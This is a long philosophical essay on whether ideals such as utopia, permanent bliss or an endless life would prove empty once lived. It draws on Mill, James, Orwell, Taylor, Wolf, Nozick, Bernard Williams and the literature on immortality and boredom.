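# Choosing what to aim for when an ideal might prove empty once lived

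## What would it mean for an ideal to turn out empty?

A society that has solved its problems, an endless life of rich experience, or permanent bliss can look like the best outcome anyone could want. Philosophers and novelists have long suspected that such outcomes would disappoint the people who had to live in them. This suspicion matters when an agent, such as a person or a political movement, chooses a *value target*, which is the outcome or set of values it aims to bring about. Many of the most attractive targets are *open-ended outcomes*, which have no planned end, so a mistake in choosing one may last as long as the outcome does. Between them, philosophers of value, psychologists and decision theorists have studied whether the suspicion is justified, what evidence could bear on it, and how much it should affect the choice.

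John Stuart Mill, the English philosopher and reformer, found his ideal empty at the age of twenty. He recounts in his *Autobiography* that he had for some years identified his own happiness with being a reformer of the world. He thought this aim was safe because it was distant, and he could always make progress towards it without ever fully attaining it. In the autumn of 1826, in what he describes as a dull state of nerves, he asked himself whether he would feel great joy if every change he was working for came about at that instant. His answer was "No!", and once the end had lost its charm, he could find no interest in the means. He kept working out of habit that winter, but doubted that he could bear to live that way for more than a year.

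Mill first blamed his education. His teachers had used praise and blame to make him associate pleasure with the public good, and his habit of analysis had worn the association away. But he also came to doubt the ideal itself. He wondered whether, if the reformers succeeded and everyone was free and physically comfortable, the pleasures of life would stop being pleasures without struggle and privation to sustain them. He worried in the same way that composers would run out of beautiful combinations of notes. His mood began to lift within half a year, when a scene in a French memoir moved him to tears. The worry about success lasted until 1828, when he read Wordsworth and found in the poems a joy that did not depend on struggle and that every improvement in human conditions would make richer. He never stopped believing that happiness is the end of life, but he concluded that people reach it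 only by aiming at something else.

The episode is fairly weak evidence about utopia. Mill asked his question when nothing pleased him, music included, so he would probably have said no to almost any prospect. He then generalised to everyone, feeling that the flaw in his life must be a flaw in life itself. The text also calls for some caution. Linda Austin, in *John Stuart Mill, the Autobiography, and the Paradox of Happiness*, describes the book as notoriously guarded, drafted in 1853–54, more than 25 years after the crisis, and then revised towards greater detachment. Mill's reasoning also has a gap unrelated to his mood. He asked whether success would make *him* happy, but the reforms might have been well worth making for the people they freed, whatever he felt.

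In "What Makes a Life Significant" (1899), the American psychologist William James describes his visit to a kind of utopia. Chautauqua, a lakeside gathering for adult education in upstate New York, was a well-drained town of many thousands in the woods, with a college, a choir of seven hundred, every kind of sport, and no poverty, crime or police. James went for a day and stayed for a week, spellbound. But when he left, he caught himself saying "Ouf! What a relief!" He attributed his relief to the lack of danger or strain there. He wrote that human emotions seem to need the sight of a struggle still going on, and at Chautauqua the struggle was already over.

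James corrected himself on the train home. Near Buffalo he saw a workman high up on the edge of an iron building, and realised that he had been looking at life as "a remote spectator", blind to the heroism of ordinary labour around him. His complaint about Chautauqua still stands, but it came from someone who likes to watch people struggle. He had enjoyed his week there, and it struck him as flat only afterwards. A visitor's sense that a town lacks drama is weak evidence about whether its residents would tire of it.

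George Orwell, writing in the left-wing weekly *Tribune* under the name John Freeman (1943), argued from literature that all efforts to describe permanent happiness have failed. Hardly anyone wants to live in H. G. Wells's future, though it has abolished war, dirt, disease and overwork, as everyone wants to do. Swift was devastating about human folly, but his noble and reasonable horses are dreary. Preachers can terrify a congregation with hell, but the Christian heaven, as writers usually portray it, "would attract nobody". Orwell thought that happiness depends on contrast. Dickens's Cratchits are convincingly happy over their Christmas dinner because they get it only once a year. Orwell compared the maker of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks that happiness consists in not having toothache.

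Orwell claimed only that people cannot describe, "nor perhaps" imagine, happiness without contrast. That falls well short of showing that they could not *live* happily without it. Stories depend on conflict, so a good life without much conflict may well make a dull book. Wordsworth's poetry also looks like a counterexample to Orwell's claim, at least for Mill. And Orwell did not think the argument counted against trying to improve the world. He thought that making wars and homelessness impossible was a perfectly good objective, and that nobody needed a detailed picture of what would follow.

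### Feeling empty and being empty

Mill imagined his ideal, James visited one, and Orwell read about several. None of them lived in one for long, and it is not obvious that they were worried about the same thing. "Empty" can describe how a life seems to the person living it. It can also describe the life. *Felt emptiness* is the experience of finding one's life boring, pointless or not worth continuing. *Actual emptiness* is a life's lack of value, whether or not the person living it notices. Since either can in principle occur without the other, there are four combinations:

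| | The life has value | The life lacks value |
|---|---|---|
| **It feels full** | Someone absorbed in work or care that deserves it | Sisyphus, once the gods make him love his stone |
| **It feels empty** | A worker who makes useful things and takes no interest in them | Sisyphus, bored and rolling his stone |

Both versions of Sisyphus come from Richard Taylor's *The Meaning of Life* (1967). In the myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever, and each time it rolls back down. Taylor argues that this life is meaningless because nothing ever comes of it, not because it is painful or hard. It would be just as bleak if the stone were a pebble. In Taylor's first variation, the stones stay at the top, and Sisyphus builds them into a beautiful and lasting temple. In the second, the stones still roll back, but the gods put a substance in his veins that gives him an insatiable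 desire to roll stones. His circumstances are the same as in the myth, but he now wants exactly what he will get for eternity, and he thinks he is in heaven.

At first Taylor treats the drug as a cheat. He writes that the life has gained "not the least shred of meaningfulness", since the same things happen as before. He reverses this verdict after reconsidering the temple. If Sisyphus finished it and had eternity to admire it, Taylor thinks the result would be "infinite boredom". He concludes that the desire to be doing what one is doing is a better meaning than any finished product could supply, and that it comes from within. A migrating bird would gain nothing from a cage with plenty of food, because flying is what matters to it.

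The temple half of this argument proves less than Taylor wants. Sisyphus is bored because Taylor stipulates that he will never do anything again, and he would escape boredom if he could start on a second building. Taylor more or less grants this when he writes that what counts is being able to begin a new task. So the argument depends mostly on the drug, and on whether wanting one's life is enough to make it worth having. Taylor did not always think it was. In a separate article, *The Meaning of Life (III)*, he holds that lives are meaningful only if they are creative, and endless stone-rolling creates nothing.

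Susan Wolf (2010), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, gives the best-developed argument that wanting something is not enough to make a life meaningful. Alongside Sisyphus, she considers a man who loves smoking pot all day, a woman whose world revolves around her goldfish, and someone who lives to copy out *War and Peace* by hand. If fulfilment were all that mattered, these lives would be as good as any other equally fulfilling life, and Wolf doubts that many of us can accept that. On her view, meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". A person must love something worth loving and be able to do something about it.

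For Wolf, feeling fulfilled by an activity, as opposed to merely enjoying it, is partly a matter of seeing it as worthwhile. So the drug that makes Sisyphus feel fulfilled by stone-rolling must either make him see something in it that isn't there or leave him too dull to notice how futile it is. In both cases he has suffered a loss, and Wolf allows that some people will think him worse off than he was when he was bored. She does not settle whether he is worse off overall. She also treats meaning as one kind of value, separate from happiness and from morality, so a life without meaning in her sense may still contain pleasure and need not be empty of all value.

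Two of the commentators in Wolf's volume, the philosopher Nomy Arpaly and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, think the appeal to objective worth is unnecessary. They reply that no normal adult would find fulfilment in gazing at a goldfish. If people only find deep fulfilment in things that suit them, fulfilment is all we need to ask about. Haidt adds that a philosopher's list of worthy activities could easily turn into snobbery, for instance about people who breed horses. Wolf answers that it does no harm for horse breeders, or analytic philosophers, to wonder whether their pursuit deserves so much attention.

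The goldfish reply works well for people as they are. If it is right, few lives will feel full yet lack value, and a lasting sense of fulfilment will be decent evidence of a good life. The reply is much less useful for the outcomes at issue here. Taylor's gods make Sisyphus feel fulfilled by altering him, and a plan for permanent bliss may well involve altering the people who are to enjoy it. Once someone has produced the feeling directly, we can no longer assume that its usual link with worthwhile activity holds.

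The opposite mismatch is a life that has value but feels empty. Wolf imagines that Sisyphus's stone, unknown to him, scares off vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby community. His labour now does some good, but she finds it hard to see how this makes *his* life more meaningful or more desirable, since he neither knows nor cares. She says nearly the same of the alienated housewife, the conscripted soldier and the assembly-line worker, who may know that their work is valuable and still reasonably feel that something is missing. So "the life has value" can mean value for the world or value for the person living it, and a reformer choosing for other people will often care about both.

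### What makes a life good for the person who lives it

Philosophers call the personal kind of value "well-being". *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) defines it as what is intrinsically good for someone, as opposed to things like wealth that are good only as a means. Most writers follow the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 division of the theories into three families, and which of the four combinations are possible depends heavily on which family one accepts.

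*Hedonism* is the view that only pleasant experience makes a life good for the person who lives it. In Jeremy Bentham's version, the simplest, a pleasure's value depends on its intensity and duration. A hedonist can almost never call a life empty if nobody feels the emptiness. The drugged Sisyphus has a good eternity because he enjoys it (provided that his restlessness between stones doesn't spoil it), and the joyless factory worker has a poor life however useful the goods. Feeling and value can still differ a little, because finding one's life pointless is partly a judgement, which can be wrong. In the winter of 1826, Mill might have thought his life not worth living even though the pleasures still to come would easily outweigh that winter's unhappiness.

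The simple version has trouble with outcomes that can last indefinitely. *Well-Being*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a soul who must choose between eighty years of very fulfilling human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which has some faint pleasure and can last as long as the soul likes. Suppose the human life contains *H* units of pleasure and the oyster gets a small amount *o* every year. On the simple version, any oyster life longer than *H*/*o* years is then better. Some people accept this, but many say they would choose the human life over an oyster life of any length. Boredom can't be their reason, since an oyster is presumably never bored. Mill's answer was to count quality as well as intensity and duration, so that no amount of a lower pleasure equals a higher one, with people who know both kinds as the judges. The standard objection is that if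 a pleasure is better because it is nobler, then something other than pleasantness makes lives good, and Mill is no longer a hedonist.

*Desire theories* start from what people want. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes Parfit's formula, on which the best thing for someone is "what, throughout his life, would best fulfil his desires". The drugged Sisyphus also does very well on this account, at least if desires that the gods have injected count like any others. But a desire theorist can explain emptiness that the person never notices. If I want my friends to like me, and they only pretend to, my desire goes unfulfilled however content I am. Mill's crisis raises a further problem for the theory. He had wanted the reforms for years, but by the time he imagined them complete he had stopped caring. Whether their arrival would have been good for him depends on whether his strong earlier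 desire still counted after he lost it, so a desire theorist has to say which desires count, and when.

On *objective-list theories*, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. The lists vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions one by the psychologist Martin Seligman, which includes positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. All four combinations are possible on these theories. The drugged Sisyphus has plenty of positive emotion and engagement, but he lacks relationships and accomplishment and will never feel their absence. The factory worker may have real accomplishments that give him no satisfaction. List theorists disagree about how much such unfelt goods are worth to the person who has them, and some hold that things benefit people only through their conscious experience. Wolf's account of meaning requires both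 the feeling and the worth.

Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, devised the case that most sharply separates the theories. Neuropsychologists can stimulate your brain to give you any experience you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose your next two years from a large library of experiences, then float in a tank with electrodes attached, believing that it is all really happening. Should you plug in for life? Nozick thought we would not, for three reasons. We want to do things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone in a tank is "an indeterminate blob". And we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

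He also tried to repair the machine by adding a *transformation machine*, which turns you into whatever sort of person you would like to be, and a *result machine*, which produces in the world every result you would have produced. This still seemed wrong to him, because the machines would be living our lives for us. In a 1989 passage, he drops the tank and describes a man whose happiness rests entirely on deceptions. Critics snicker behind his back, the wife he believes is faithful has affairs, and the children he believes love him detest him. Few of us would wish that life on our own children, however good it felt to them.

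A hedonist has to say that the tank is as good as an equally pleasant real life, and better than most. On a desire theory, its value depends on what the customer wants. Someone who wants to write a novel loses out in the tank without ever finding out, while someone who only wants to feel like a novelist loses nothing. Nozick saw this and deliberately went further in the 1989 passage. He wrote that connection with reality is important "whether or not we desire it", and that we desire it because it is important. This puts him with the list theorists, who hold that even a customer with no interest in reality misses something good in the tank.

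Hawkins observes in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement* that many philosophers have taken the case to refute every theory that looks only at mental states, but she thinks its implications are more complex. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, ethics manuals long treated the case as a knock-down objection to hedonism, until experimental surveys in the 2010s gave good reason to doubt that it is so compelling. Even if the case refutes no theory, it shows what the disagreement is about, because people can agree on every detail of what life in the tank would feel like and still disagree about whether it is a good life.

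Another of Nozick's arguments applies to permanent bliss even if nobody is deceived. He imagines a graph of a person's happiness over a lifetime. If only the total mattered, we would not care whether the line rose or fell, as long as the area under it was the same. He thinks most of us prefer the rising line and would give up some happiness to get it, though perhaps not a vast amount. Bliss that starts at its maximum and stays there is a flat line, so someone who shares this preference will find something missing from it, even though every moment is as happy as it could be.

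### Two kinds of doubt

An agent who hesitates over an ideal may therefore have either of two doubts. *Empirical uncertainty* is doubt about what an outcome would be like to live through, such as whether the residents of a permanent Chautauqua would be restless by the tenth summer. *Evaluative uncertainty* is doubt about whether an outcome would be valuable, given what it is like. Nozick removes the empirical kind by stipulating that his machine delivers whatever experience the customer orders. He insists that the remaining question is one "of value", and he distinguishes it from the question of whether you could know that you are not in the tank already.

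It is easy to confuse doubt about whether an ideal would make us happy with doubt about whether it is worthwhile. Mill asked himself an empirical question, whether he would be happy if his reforms were achieved. When the answer was no, he concluded that he had nothing left to live for, which follows only if his own happiness was the whole value of the reforms. Orwell's complaint about the Houyhnhnms could be a forecast that we would be miserable among them, or it could equally be a judgement that their existence, which seems to suit them well enough, is "hardly worth leading". Anyone who had lived there could correct a forecast of misery, but it is much less clear what a contented Houyhnhnm could say to change the mind of a reader who thinks the life not worth leading.

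The distinction matters in practice because the two kinds of emptiness have to be investigated differently. Suppose a thousand volunteers spent fifty years in a working utopia and reported every day that they were happy and absorbed. That would be excellent evidence against felt emptiness, at least for people like them and for the first fifty years. It would do little to show that they were not in the position of the drugged Sisyphus, who would give the same reports. Progress on that question requires arguments, and cases like the goldfish and the tank that test what we are prepared to accept, but these don't help predict whether anyone will be bored.

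The two kinds of doubt affect each other. A convinced hedonist who knew how pleasant an outcome would be, and for how long, would have no further questions about its value for the people in it. A list theorist would also need to know whether the friendships were real and whether anyone accomplished anything. These are empirical questions too, but measuring mood won't answer them. One's view of well-being therefore determines which facts are worth collecting. Experience can also inform one's view of well-being. Mill wanted people who had tried both kinds of pleasure to judge between them, which makes experience a sort of evidence about value, and boredom may sometimes be a perception that a life is poor rather than just a passing mood.

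When an outcome is open-ended, neither doubt is likely to go away before an agent has to choose. Even if the first century is happy, the tenth might not be, and philosophers have argued about hedonism since Plato's *Protagoras*. How should the agent choose a value target while either doubt remains?

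## Would an endless life become boring?

How heavily an agent should weigh the risk of felt emptiness depends partly on how likely it is. The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought an endless human life was certain to feel empty. Most of the later debate about immortality and boredom responds to his essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973).

The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek, which Leoš Janáček made into an opera. Its heroine, Elina Makropulos, is the daughter of a sixteenth-century court physician who tried out an elixir of life on her. In the story she is 342 years old and, by Williams's account, stopped ageing at 42. She is a celebrated singer, but she is cold, indifferent and joyless, and singing and silence are the same to her. Another dose would give her 300 more years, but she refuses it and dies.

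Williams thought she was bored because everything that could happen to a woman of her character, and make sense to her, had already happened. He denied that she had simply been unlucky in her temperament. For a life to freeze up as hers did, he wrote, "it is enough, almost, that she has a human character at all".

### Why Williams thought boredom was inevitable

Williams begins by asking why death is bad for the person who dies. If I want to finish a book, dying would stop me, so I have a reason to avoid it. But many desires give no such reason. Someone who wants to eat whenever she is hungry, or to go on wearing youthful clothes if she reaches her nineties, loses nothing by dying first. Williams calls these desires conditional, because they concern only what happens if she is alive. He then imagines a person who rationally considers suicide and decides to go on living. The desire that led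 him to go on cannot have been conditional on his being alive, since he was deciding whether to stay alive. This is a *categorical desire*, which gives a reason to stay alive because it does not depend on already expecting to be alive. Wanting to care for one's child or to travel the world are typical examples.

Most people have a network of categorical desires and can lose several without losing their reason to live. Williams doubted, however, that a bare desire to stay alive would be enough once someone seriously asks why she should go on. She needs to want something else as well. He could therefore think both that death is usually an evil and that immortality would be worse, since death comes too early for people who still have categorical desires and too late for those who have outlived them.

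Williams sets two conditions for having a reason to want an endless life. The person who lives on must be me, and the life must offer some hope of satisfying the desires I have now. The philosopher John Martin Fischer calls these the identity condition and the attractiveness condition. Williams argues that nobody can meet both for ever. If my character stays much the same, I will eventually use up everything that appeals to someone like me. If it changes enough to develop new interests, the person enjoying them will no longer be the one who hoped to live for ever.

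Behrendt (2022), in *The Future Is Not What It Used to Be*, finds a second dilemma inside the first. If Elina's character does stay fixed, her experiences may either repeat or remain very varied. If they repeat, she grows tired of them. If they remain varied, Williams wonders how her character could stay fixed, and answers that she would have to become so withdrawn that they did not really affect her. She ends up detached from life in both cases, but bored only if her experiences repeat.

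Williams thought that a drug could not cure the boredom of an endless life, because the boredom is not just a tiresome side effect. It is "almost perceptual in character", a reaction to the poverty of one's relation to one's surroundings. If that is right, someone who took the drug would stop noticing that nothing was worth her attention any more, but nothing would have improved. Williams adds that a person may escape boredom only because he doesn't notice or reflect enough. We could keep an immortal content at every moment by taking away the awareness of other times and possibilities that would have made him discontented. This is very close to what the gods do to Sisyphus in Taylor's story. Williams treats felt emptiness as a way of detecting actual emptiness, so getting rid of the feeling only removes a way of detecting the problem.

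But perceptions can be mistaken, as Mill's was when he concluded that he had nothing left to live for. Williams has to show that an immortal who came to the same conclusion would eventually be right.

### Changing one's desires without becoming someone else

A natural reply to Williams is that people take up new interests all the time. The philosopher Aaron Smuts made this reply in 2009, and Gorman, in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, quotes his complaint that Williams ignores "an evolving set of overlapping categorical desires". Suppose a woman has five main projects and replaces one of them every decade. Each decade she keeps four of the five, but after fifty years she may have none of the originals. Many ordinary lives go roughly like this, and nobody concludes that the young woman has ceased to exist.

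Smuts reads Williams as holding that any difference in my categorical desires would make me a different person. An immortal would then have to pursue the same projects forever, and doing the same kinds of things over and over is boring. Gorman agrees that this argument fails, partly because of its view of identity and partly because repetition often isn't boring. Making one scientific discovery after another presumably wouldn't be. But Gorman doubts that Williams intended this argument. In a later essay, *Persons, Character and Morality*, Williams says that a future may not interest a man now, but that he might regain an interest in it if he could see the series of changes "leading from here to there". This comes close to allowing what Smuts describes.

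There are further reasons to relax the identity condition. Mitchell-Yellin points out in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality* that personalities change significantly over an ordinary life, and we still think the old person is the one who was young. Some philosophers, following Parfit, also hold that what matters to us in survival is a looser connection than strict identity. So I think Smuts's point succeeds against the half of the dilemma about changing characters. An immortal can change a great deal, as long as she changes gradually and each stage makes sense given the one before. Williams then needs a different argument to show that any such series of changes must end.

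### Whether Williams applies a double standard

Fischer, who calls people on Williams's side "Immortality Curmudgeons", objects to Williams's claim that "nothing less will do for eternity than something that makes boredom *unthinkable*". We all get bored sometimes and don't think it makes our lives meaningless, so Fischer asks why an endless life should have to meet a higher standard.

Hunter Steele made a similar point in 1976. He said we ask only that boredom not take up more than a certain proportion of a mortal life, and that a reasonably happy man would gladly accept an eternity in which he was no more bored, proportionally, than he had ever been. Burley (2008), in *Immortality and boredom*, calls this incoherent because percentages do not apply to infinite durations. An infinite life could contain boredom lasting any finite length of time and still have room for more.

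Burley is only half right about this. We can define the long-run proportion of time a person spends bored as the limit of *b*(*T*)/*T* as *T* grows, where *b*(*T*) is the time she spends bored during the first *T* years. For someone who is bored every Sunday for ever, it is one seventh. But the proportion is a poor guide to whether a life is bearable, because someone who is bored without a break for her first million years, and never again, has a long-run proportion of zero. Steele's happy man should therefore not rely on it when considering his offer, since it puts no limit on how long he might be bored at a stretch.

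Williams feared boredom that never ends. Jeremy Wisnewski (2005) makes this explicit by distinguishing everyday boredom from "fatal boredom", which he defines as having no categorical desires left. Gorman thinks this definition is slightly off. A sleeping beauty who wakes with no memories and has not yet formed any projects has no categorical desires, but she isn't bored. On Gorman's account, boredom is an emotional *reaction* to having nothing left to pursue, whether it is boredom with one thing or with everything. It is fleeting if the person only seems to have run out of things that could interest her, as happened to Mill, and insurmountable if she really has. An endless life is at risk from insurmountable boredom with everything. On this reading Williams has no double standard, because such boredom would ruin a mortal life too, but mortals have much less time in which to reach it.

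In *Immortality Without Boredom* (2009), Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa draw on the psychology of boredom to distinguish situational boredom, a response to particular circumstances, from habitual boredom, which is more like a trait. They conclude that Williams has given no persuasive argument that an immortal must be bored. Boredom with activities need not become boredom with life, since a person could tire of a thousand hobbies in turn without coming to find everything dull. But the distinction doesn't rule out the case that worries Gorman, in which a cheerful person with no tendency to boredom correctly sees, after ten thousand years, that nothing is left for her. We can't learn whether that would happen by studying people who live for eighty years.

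### The argument, premise by premise

Gorman rebuilds the argument around running out of pursuits. In slightly simplified wording, it goes:

1. If you have no categorical desires, you will become permanently and intolerably bored.
2. If you are permanently and intolerably bored, you have no reason to live.
3. So if you have no categorical desires, you will come to have no reason to live. (From 1 and 2)
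4. Any categorical desire runs out in a finite time. **(Gorman rejects this.)**
5. There are only finitely many categorical desires to pursue. **(Gorman replaces this.)**
6. So someone who pursued them all would run out in a finite time. (From 4 and 5)
7. An infinite time is longer than any finite time.
8. So an immortal who pursues categorical desires is sooner or later left with nothing to live for. (From 3, 6 and 7)
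9. Someone who does not pursue categorical desires has no reason to live.
10. So an immortal ends up with no reason to live whether she pursues them or not. (From 8 and 9)
11. So if you are immortal, you will have no reason to go on living. (From 10)
12. Living with no reason to live is undesirable.
13. So immortality is undesirable.

In step 6, if there are *N* pursuits and the *i*th can hold your interest for *t*ᵢ years, you will have used them all up after at most *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*<sub>N</sub> years. That sum is guaranteed to be finite only if *N* and every *t*ᵢ are finite. An immortal would therefore never run out of interesting pursuits if she had infinitely many that each lasted at least a year, say, or one that lasted for ever.

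Premise 5 is implausible as it stands, because people keep inventing new things to do. Gorman notes that in 1950 nobody could have foreseen a career as a skilled hacker. Gorman therefore replaces it with premise 5\*, which says that each *person* has only finitely many pursuits that are genuinely accessible to her. On Gorman's reading, Williams's two conditions limit what someone can come to want, given who she is and what she has already done. I am free to take up Japanese or oil painting tomorrow, but I may not be able to take an interest in it. In a later chapter, *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, Gorman gives the example of someone who wants to love opera in order to share her grandmother's passion. She may go again and again and never come to love it.

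An immortal also can't solve this problem by adopting hobbies just to have something to live for. If I want to fly to London, I take an "interest" in finding my seat on the plane, but finding my seat gives me no independent reason to do anything. Gorman thinks projects chosen only to prevent boredom would be similar, and that they would be alienating because the person would not identify with them.

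This makes premise 5\* possible, but Gorman gives little reason to think it is true. Ruling out some pursuits need not leave a finite number, since an infinite set can lose many members and still be infinite. Williams needs each person's character to be so restrictive that only finitely many remain. Gorman proposes that Williams took this to be a fact of human psychology, but nobody has established it. In the later chapter, Gorman is unsure whether it holds and calls it "a real risk".

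The first two premises, which Gorman does not challenge, are also open to doubt. Geoffrey Scarre, whom Burley quotes, suggests that beings who could withstand immortality would have to be either much duller than we are or more godlike, with infinite patience and tranquillity. If a person could become that tranquil, she might lack categorical desires without minding, and premise 1 would be false. Premise 2 relies on Williams's view that a person's reasons to live come from what she wants. Mitchell-Yellin mentions an alternative that Larry Temkin has considered, on which objective values can give someone a reason to keep living whatever her desires and projects. On that view, an immortal doctor who was bored beyond recovery might still have a reason to live because her patients needed her, and her life would still have value even if this gave her little comfort.

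### Pursuits that might last for ever

Most replies to Williams dispute premise 4. Fischer replies that some pleasures are repeatable. He and Mitchell-Yellin list doing mathematics, eating fine food, listening to beautiful music and having sex, and argue that such pleasures could give someone a reason to live for ever. They suspect that Williams is misled by a bad metaphor, in which our projects are like the books in a large but finite library, which we would eventually finish reading.

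Gorman accepts the library, provided that each person has their own, but replies that boredom is a response to a lack of interest rather than a lack of pleasure. A dedicated mathematician has had enough after six or seven straight hours, although mathematics hasn't changed. Someone who watches *The Wizard of Oz* five times in a row stops caring about it, but a few months later she may notice the cinematography of the Yellow Brick Road scenes and enjoy it again. By the hundredth viewing, she may have run out of ways to engage with it. On this account, a pursuit has a limited number of features that a given person can care about, and once she has exhausted them, her boredom becomes insurmountable. She would still have pleasant things available to her but would be too bored to enjoy them.

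This is a plausible account of films. I'm less sure that it works for food, because hunger comes back every day whether or not the meal is interesting. Burley quotes Christine Overall's remark that a dog who could wake each morning to breakfast and a walk would probably be happy to do so for eternity. Burley and Gorman both think that people need more than that. Burley doubts that anyone, after deep reflection, could consider one pleasurable sensation after another a desirable way to live a human life. But this is a judgement about value, of the kind that made many people refuse to swap places with the oyster, and it is no evidence that the person living the life would be bored. A hedonist could accept the dog's eternity. (Whether endless repetition would make a life any *better*, even for someone who never tired of it, is a separate question.)

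There is little direct evidence. Temkin reports being told that the philosopher Frances Kamm never tires of visiting art museums, and that Parfit never tired of *The Marriage of Figaro* or *Tristan and Isolde*. These reports cover only some decades, during which the museums and opera were interspersed with other activities.

Wisnewski allows that all of someone's categorical desires might run out, but argues that they could come back. In Burley's account of the example, an immortal wants to be the best musician ever by mastering every instrument. He succeeds after a little under a million years and sinks into fatal boredom. A few hundred years later, somebody invents a new instrument and his desire revives. Since people can go on inventing instruments, this could continue for ever. Film, video and virtual reality similarly revive the desire of a second immortal, who wants to experience every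 possible bodily pleasure.

Burley replies that the musician's desire is competitive, and that his advantage over his rivals is absurd. A basketball player could be proud of being the league's top scorer even if he were an inch taller than everyone else. But a musician with a million years to practise is more like Gulliver beating highly trained Lilliputians in a race by walking briskly, which would give him hardly anything to be proud of. Burley says the second example assumes what Williams denies, since bodily pleasures are exactly what Williams would expect an immortal to get bored of. The example also treats new means of getting pleasure as if they were new pleasures, and there may be far fewer new pleasures than new means.

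The Gulliver case is less damaging than it looks because it concerns whether the musician is *entitled* to feel satisfied, and he might feel satisfied anyway. It also depends on the word "best", since a musician who simply loves learning instruments has no rivals to be unfair to. Gorman's objection is better because it applies to this musician too. He needs an infinite supply of *interestingly different* instruments. A guitar with twice as many strings might qualify, but a trumpet with a slightly longer bell probably wouldn't, and if he learned it just to have something to do, he would no longer have the desire that once kept him going. Wisnewski's story also doesn't explain why the musician would stay alive during those few hundred years. By hypothesis he has nothing to live for, so he would have no reason not to end his life if he could. If the hope of a new instrument keeps him going,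 then he never ran out of categorical desires.

### Two ways out

Gorman thinks that an immortal could escape boredom if she had even one pursuit that never ended and never stopped being interesting. One such pursuit might be trying to paint her best painting yet. Finishing a masterpiece satisfies this desire but doesn't end it, since she can always try to do better next time. The work need not get stale, because style, subject and colour can vary without limit. Another might be doing one good deed a day. The aim stays the same, but the deeds differ because the people who need help and the help they need keep changing.

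The pursuit in the painting example could be endless without staying interesting, because the improvements could become too small to see. Suppose the paintings are scored on a scale from 0 to 1, and the *n*th scores 1 − 1/2ⁿ. Every painting is then the best so far, but after the twentieth, each improvement is less than a millionth of the scale, and no painter could see it. Gorman anticipates the worry about diminishing returns, and answers that we may be unable to imagine what kinds of improvement an infinite life would make possible. That is fair, but it is a reason to leave the question open rather than to be optimistic. The good deeds avoid this problem, but they require a world in which people still lack something.

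The other way to escape boredom is to forget. Human memory is finite, so a pianist who stopped playing for a thousand years might come back as a beginner and love it again. If she has really lost what she knew, the piano has new things to offer her, and her interest responds to them. So although Williams might say that forgetting only dulls her awareness, like the drug, I don't think it does, at least on Gorman's account of boredom.

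Gorman has other doubts about forgetting. Memory is selective, so you probably remember the day you graduated from high school much better than the day ten days later, and an immortal may never forget the pursuits that absorbed her most. Even if she does forget them, she may find it futile to start again. Gorman imagines a therapist who tells a patient that he can enjoy life only by taking a pill that erases part of his memory, so that the same things feel new. Some people would welcome the pill and others would be disturbed by it, just as some people reread *Harry Potter* whenever their memory of it fades and others see no point. An intelligent immortal could work out that she had probably exhausted her current passion several times before, even if she remembered none of those times. A stronger pill could make her forget that she had ever forgotten anything. But such a large break in her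 mental life might mean that someone else was enjoying the piano, in which case Williams's identity condition would not be met.

### Whether desires are the right thing to count

All of this assumes that categorical desires can both give people reasons to live and make them the same people over time, as Williams supposes. Even the definition has problems. Gorman grants that a desire may not fall neatly into one category or the other, and refers readers to chapters by Ben Bradley and Kris McDaniel and by Connie Rosati. According to Mitchell-Yellin, one of Rosati's points is that the same aim can be the object of either kind of desire. One author may want to live in order to finish her book, while another may want to finish hers only if she will be alive anyway.

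Mitchell-Yellin argues that no kind of desire can both make someone the same person over time and give her a reason to live. If Elina has lost all her categorical desires, and shared categorical desires are what make someone the same person, then the woman on stage is not Elina, and Elina was never bored. If she still has the desires but they no longer move her, then having a categorical desire is not enough to give someone a reason to live. She must also identify with it. A second desire can't explain this identification, because she might be alienated from that one too, and so on without end.

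The first half of this depends on a strict reading of the identity condition, which Williams can loosen by allowing gradual change. I think the second half is right, but it calls for repairing Williams's argument more than rejecting it. Mitchell-Yellin keeps both of Williams's conditions and restates them in terms of *values*. On his account, to value something is to be disposed to think it good, to respond to it emotionally, to see oneself as having reasons to do so, and to be moved to protect or promote it. With this change, he thinks the greatest threat to an endless life becomes the disappearance from the world of the things one values, rather than getting too much of what one wants.

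Behrendt raises a similar worry about the old person who complains that everything is getting worse. The local shop closes, printed books vanish and manners decline. None of these changes is a catastrophe, but a person who lives long enough may find that little of what she cared about is left, and may withdraw from the world to protect her attachment to it. Behrendt argues that this withdrawal can become as final as Elina's, even though Elina had used up what her world offered and had not lost things she still wanted.

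This partly undermines the escapes from boredom. The painter with an inexhaustible passion also needs paint, and probably other people who care about paintings. Burley makes the same point about Wisnewski's musician, whose ambition makes sense only if a musical culture lasts as long as he does. But Behrendt's examples don't show that the losses are inevitable. New things to value also appear, and some people welcome them even at ninety.

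### Who has reason to bet on an endless life?

Gorman concludes that Williams was wrong to think boredom is inevitable, and that some people might flourish forever. They would need an endlessly interesting pursuit, the ability to acquire one without alienation, or a temperament that doesn't find it futile to return to forgotten projects they have probably exhausted before. But a person can't tell whether she meets any of these conditions without living far longer than anyone has. Someone who has happily reread novels all her life still doesn't know how she would react if rereading were all that was left. Gorman therefore argues that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of the people who would flourish. Gorman also sets out the choice as a table of infinite gains and losses, which ordinary decision theory cannot handle, and recommends great caution.

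The point about self-knowledge seems to me the most secure result in this debate, but it applies in both directions. If I can't know that I would flourish for ever, I can't know that I would be bored either, so ignorance alone does not favour refusing the elixir. Gorman is more even-handed in his later chapter, where he says that it would be irrational either to take or to refuse the elixir with anything like confidence. In *Immortality and Meaning* (2009), Burley likewise proposes that neither side has firm grounds for its claims, and suspects that the debate still lacks a coherent footing.

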